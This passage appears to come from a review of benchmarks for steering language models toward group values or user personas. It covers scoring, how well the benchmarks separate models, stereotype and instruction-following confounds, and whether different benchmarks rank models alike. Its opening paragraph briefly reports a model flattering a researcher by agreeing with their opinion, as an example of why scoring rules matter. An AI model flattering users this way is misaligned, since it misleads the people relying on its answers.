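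Another example from the toolkit shows why the tester's scoring rule matters. The unsteered model flattered a researcher by agreeing with their opinion. After steering, it replied that it was just an AI assistant without opinions, which the paper describes as more balanced. A score based only on whether the model agrees would count this evasion as a success.

### Which benchmarks separate current models

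The published scores for STEER-BENCH, *PERSPECTRA*, *CommunityBench* and SimBench come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether these benchmarks can still tell the best models apart. The most recent results are in *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 2,460 tasks.

Each model receives a profile with hundreds of details about an invented person and then runs an everyday errand for that person. The errand never mentions the trait under test. For example, the model has to order a meal for a vegan. The same errand can be presented as a questionnaire, a chat, a website or a desktop application. Fixed rules check about four-fifths of the results.

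Scores ranged from 50.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 84.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The scores don't establish which of the leading models is best. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5.5 (82.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (82.1%) overall, but the order of the three reversed on 1,086 chat and web tasks that 18 models completed under the same conditions. When Huang and colleagues ran two other models three times, scores for the same format differed by up to 4.7 points.

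The overall score is also a weak measure of values, because 1,404 of the tasks are about interests such as food, sport and media. On the roughly 135 tasks about a person's motivations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 88.6%, although Opus was 11 points behind overall. With so few tasks, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the leading models are statistically tied.

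*AgentPersonaBench* also provides the best evidence on whether questionnaires predict behaviour. On 140 errands that appeared in all four formats, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% of the questionnaires and GPT-6 Astra 85.0%, so a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have considered the two models equal. Yet Luna passed all four formats on only 37.9% of the errands, compared with 64.3% for Astra. Some of Luna's failures may come from trouble operating the desktop application, but its pass rate was also about 16 percentage points lower than Astra's in chat, which requires no clicking.

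*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a reward model's score on the benchmark correlates strongly with the quality of a language model's answers when the reward model is used to select those answers or train the language model. Few other benchmarks have been tested this way.

| Benchmark | Target | Response format | Score | Baseline | Human ceiling | Side-effect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
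| STEER-BENCH | Reddit communities | Multiple choice | Accuracy, best 64.6% | Unsteered model, up to 54.9% | 81%, with fewer options | None |
| CommunityBench | Reddit communities | Choices, percentages and free text | Accuracy at choosing the preferred answer, best 40.3% | Guessing, about 25% | None | None |
| AgentPersonaBench | One or more traits of an invented person | Questionnaire, chat, website and application | Share of tasks passed, best 84.7% | Guessing, which varies by task | None | None |
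| PERSPECTRA | None, tests understanding | Counting and choosing | Accuracy, best 36% to 85% by task | Guessing, 50% on the two-option task | 44% to 91% by task | None |
| AI Steerability 360 | Set by the tester | Set by the tester | Set by the tester | Unsteered model | Set by the tester | Answer quality in the main example |
| Explained earlier: OpinionQA, the IBM steerability index, SimBench, Population Fidelity, EVALUESTEER | Groups, traits or user profiles | Mostly fixed choices or percentages | Distance, movement or accuracy | Default answers, an even split or no profile | Mostly none | None |

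The field is weakest in the last column, though *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is an exception. It requires a steering method to control the model, preserve its abilities and withstand changes to the prompt, all at the same setting. Some methods that look successful on unaltered prompts fail this combined test.

### Whether high scores reward stereotypes

STEER-BENCH gives each community one correct answer per question and instructs GPT-4o to write questions that the two sides would answer differently. A model can therefore get full marks by treating every member of a forum as a typical member. AgentPersonaBench has a similar problem with some traits. An agent for a person who is sceptical of social media fails if it installs a photo-sharing app, although some sceptics use one. The vegan's dinner doesn't have this problem, because vegans avoid meat by definition.

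One reply is that a user may want the typical view, for instance to prepare for a debate. The typical view is a reasonable target if the benchmark's name and description make clear that this is what it measures. Another reply is to score the whole distribution of answers, as SimBench and Population Fidelity do, so that exaggerating a majority lowers the score.

A benchmark that scores distributions needs a baseline that gives every answer the same percentage. In *CommunityBench*, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the communities' distributions, but it identified the most popular answer only 9.6% of the time, and its ranking of the answers was unrelated to the communities' ranking. It may have given nearly even percentages, which are fairly close to the distribution of any divided community.

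The criticism is right about benchmarks with a single correct answer, and testers can measure how much it matters. On STEER-BENCH questions that both communities answer the same way, they can count how often the model gives different answers when steered toward each community. A high rate would mean that steering produces differences that don't exist between the communities.

### Whether benchmarks measure instruction-following

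A model may score well because it follows instructions carefully, whatever they are. The toolkit's example with commas tests only this. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.79 with a test of instruction-following and at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends most on broad knowledge and reasoning. But with eight models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.2 to 0.96 for the first correlation and 0.7 to 0.99 for the second, so the data can't establish whether knowledge and reasoning matter more than instruction-following.

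*AgentPersonaBench* tries to avoid the problem by never telling the agent to act on the trait, so the agent has to notice that a detail in the profile is relevant to the errand. Huang and colleagues describe the result as largely independent of general competence, and some cases support them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated the phone correctly for the social-media sceptic but chose the wrong apps, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol chose suitable ones. But general competence does help, since overall scores within OpenAI's GPT-6 models rose with price, from 59.8% for Luna to 76.0% for Sol and 82.1% for Astra.

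A model must follow instructions to be steerable, so a benchmark should not try to remove instruction-following entirely. The criticism that a benchmark measures only instruction-following is strongest when the prompt contains the answer and the model has to repeat it. A tester can add a control task that is equally demanding but unrelated to values, such as using a particular layout. If the models rank in the same order on the control task and the steering test, the benchmark adds little to an ordinary test of instruction-following.

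### Whether benchmarks rank models alike

No published study seems to have tested whether steerability benchmarks rank models similarly. STEER-BENCH and *CommunityBench* tested seven of the same models, so their published scores allow a rough comparison. The table gives the rank correlation between models' scores on each *CommunityBench* task and their accuracy on STEER-BENCH when the prompt identifies the community only by name.

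| CommunityBench task | All seven models | Without DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer a community prefers | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Identify a community from its preferences | 0.25 | 1.00 |

One doubtful result is enough to reduce good agreement to almost none. The DeepSeek versions may also differ between the two studies. Without DeepSeek, the models' rankings match exactly on the task that most directly tests knowledge of communities, which is consistent with STEER-BENCH measuring such knowledge. Six models are too few to prove this, and because they range from 7 to 72 billion parameters, size alone could explain much of the agreement.

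STEER-BENCH and SimBench share five models in their published results. When the STEER-BENCH prompt gives only the community's name, the two benchmarks rank these models in the same order except for DeepSeek-V3. All five models are old. A better comparison would run several benchmarks on the same current models of similar size, and repeat each benchmark to measure how consistent its results are.
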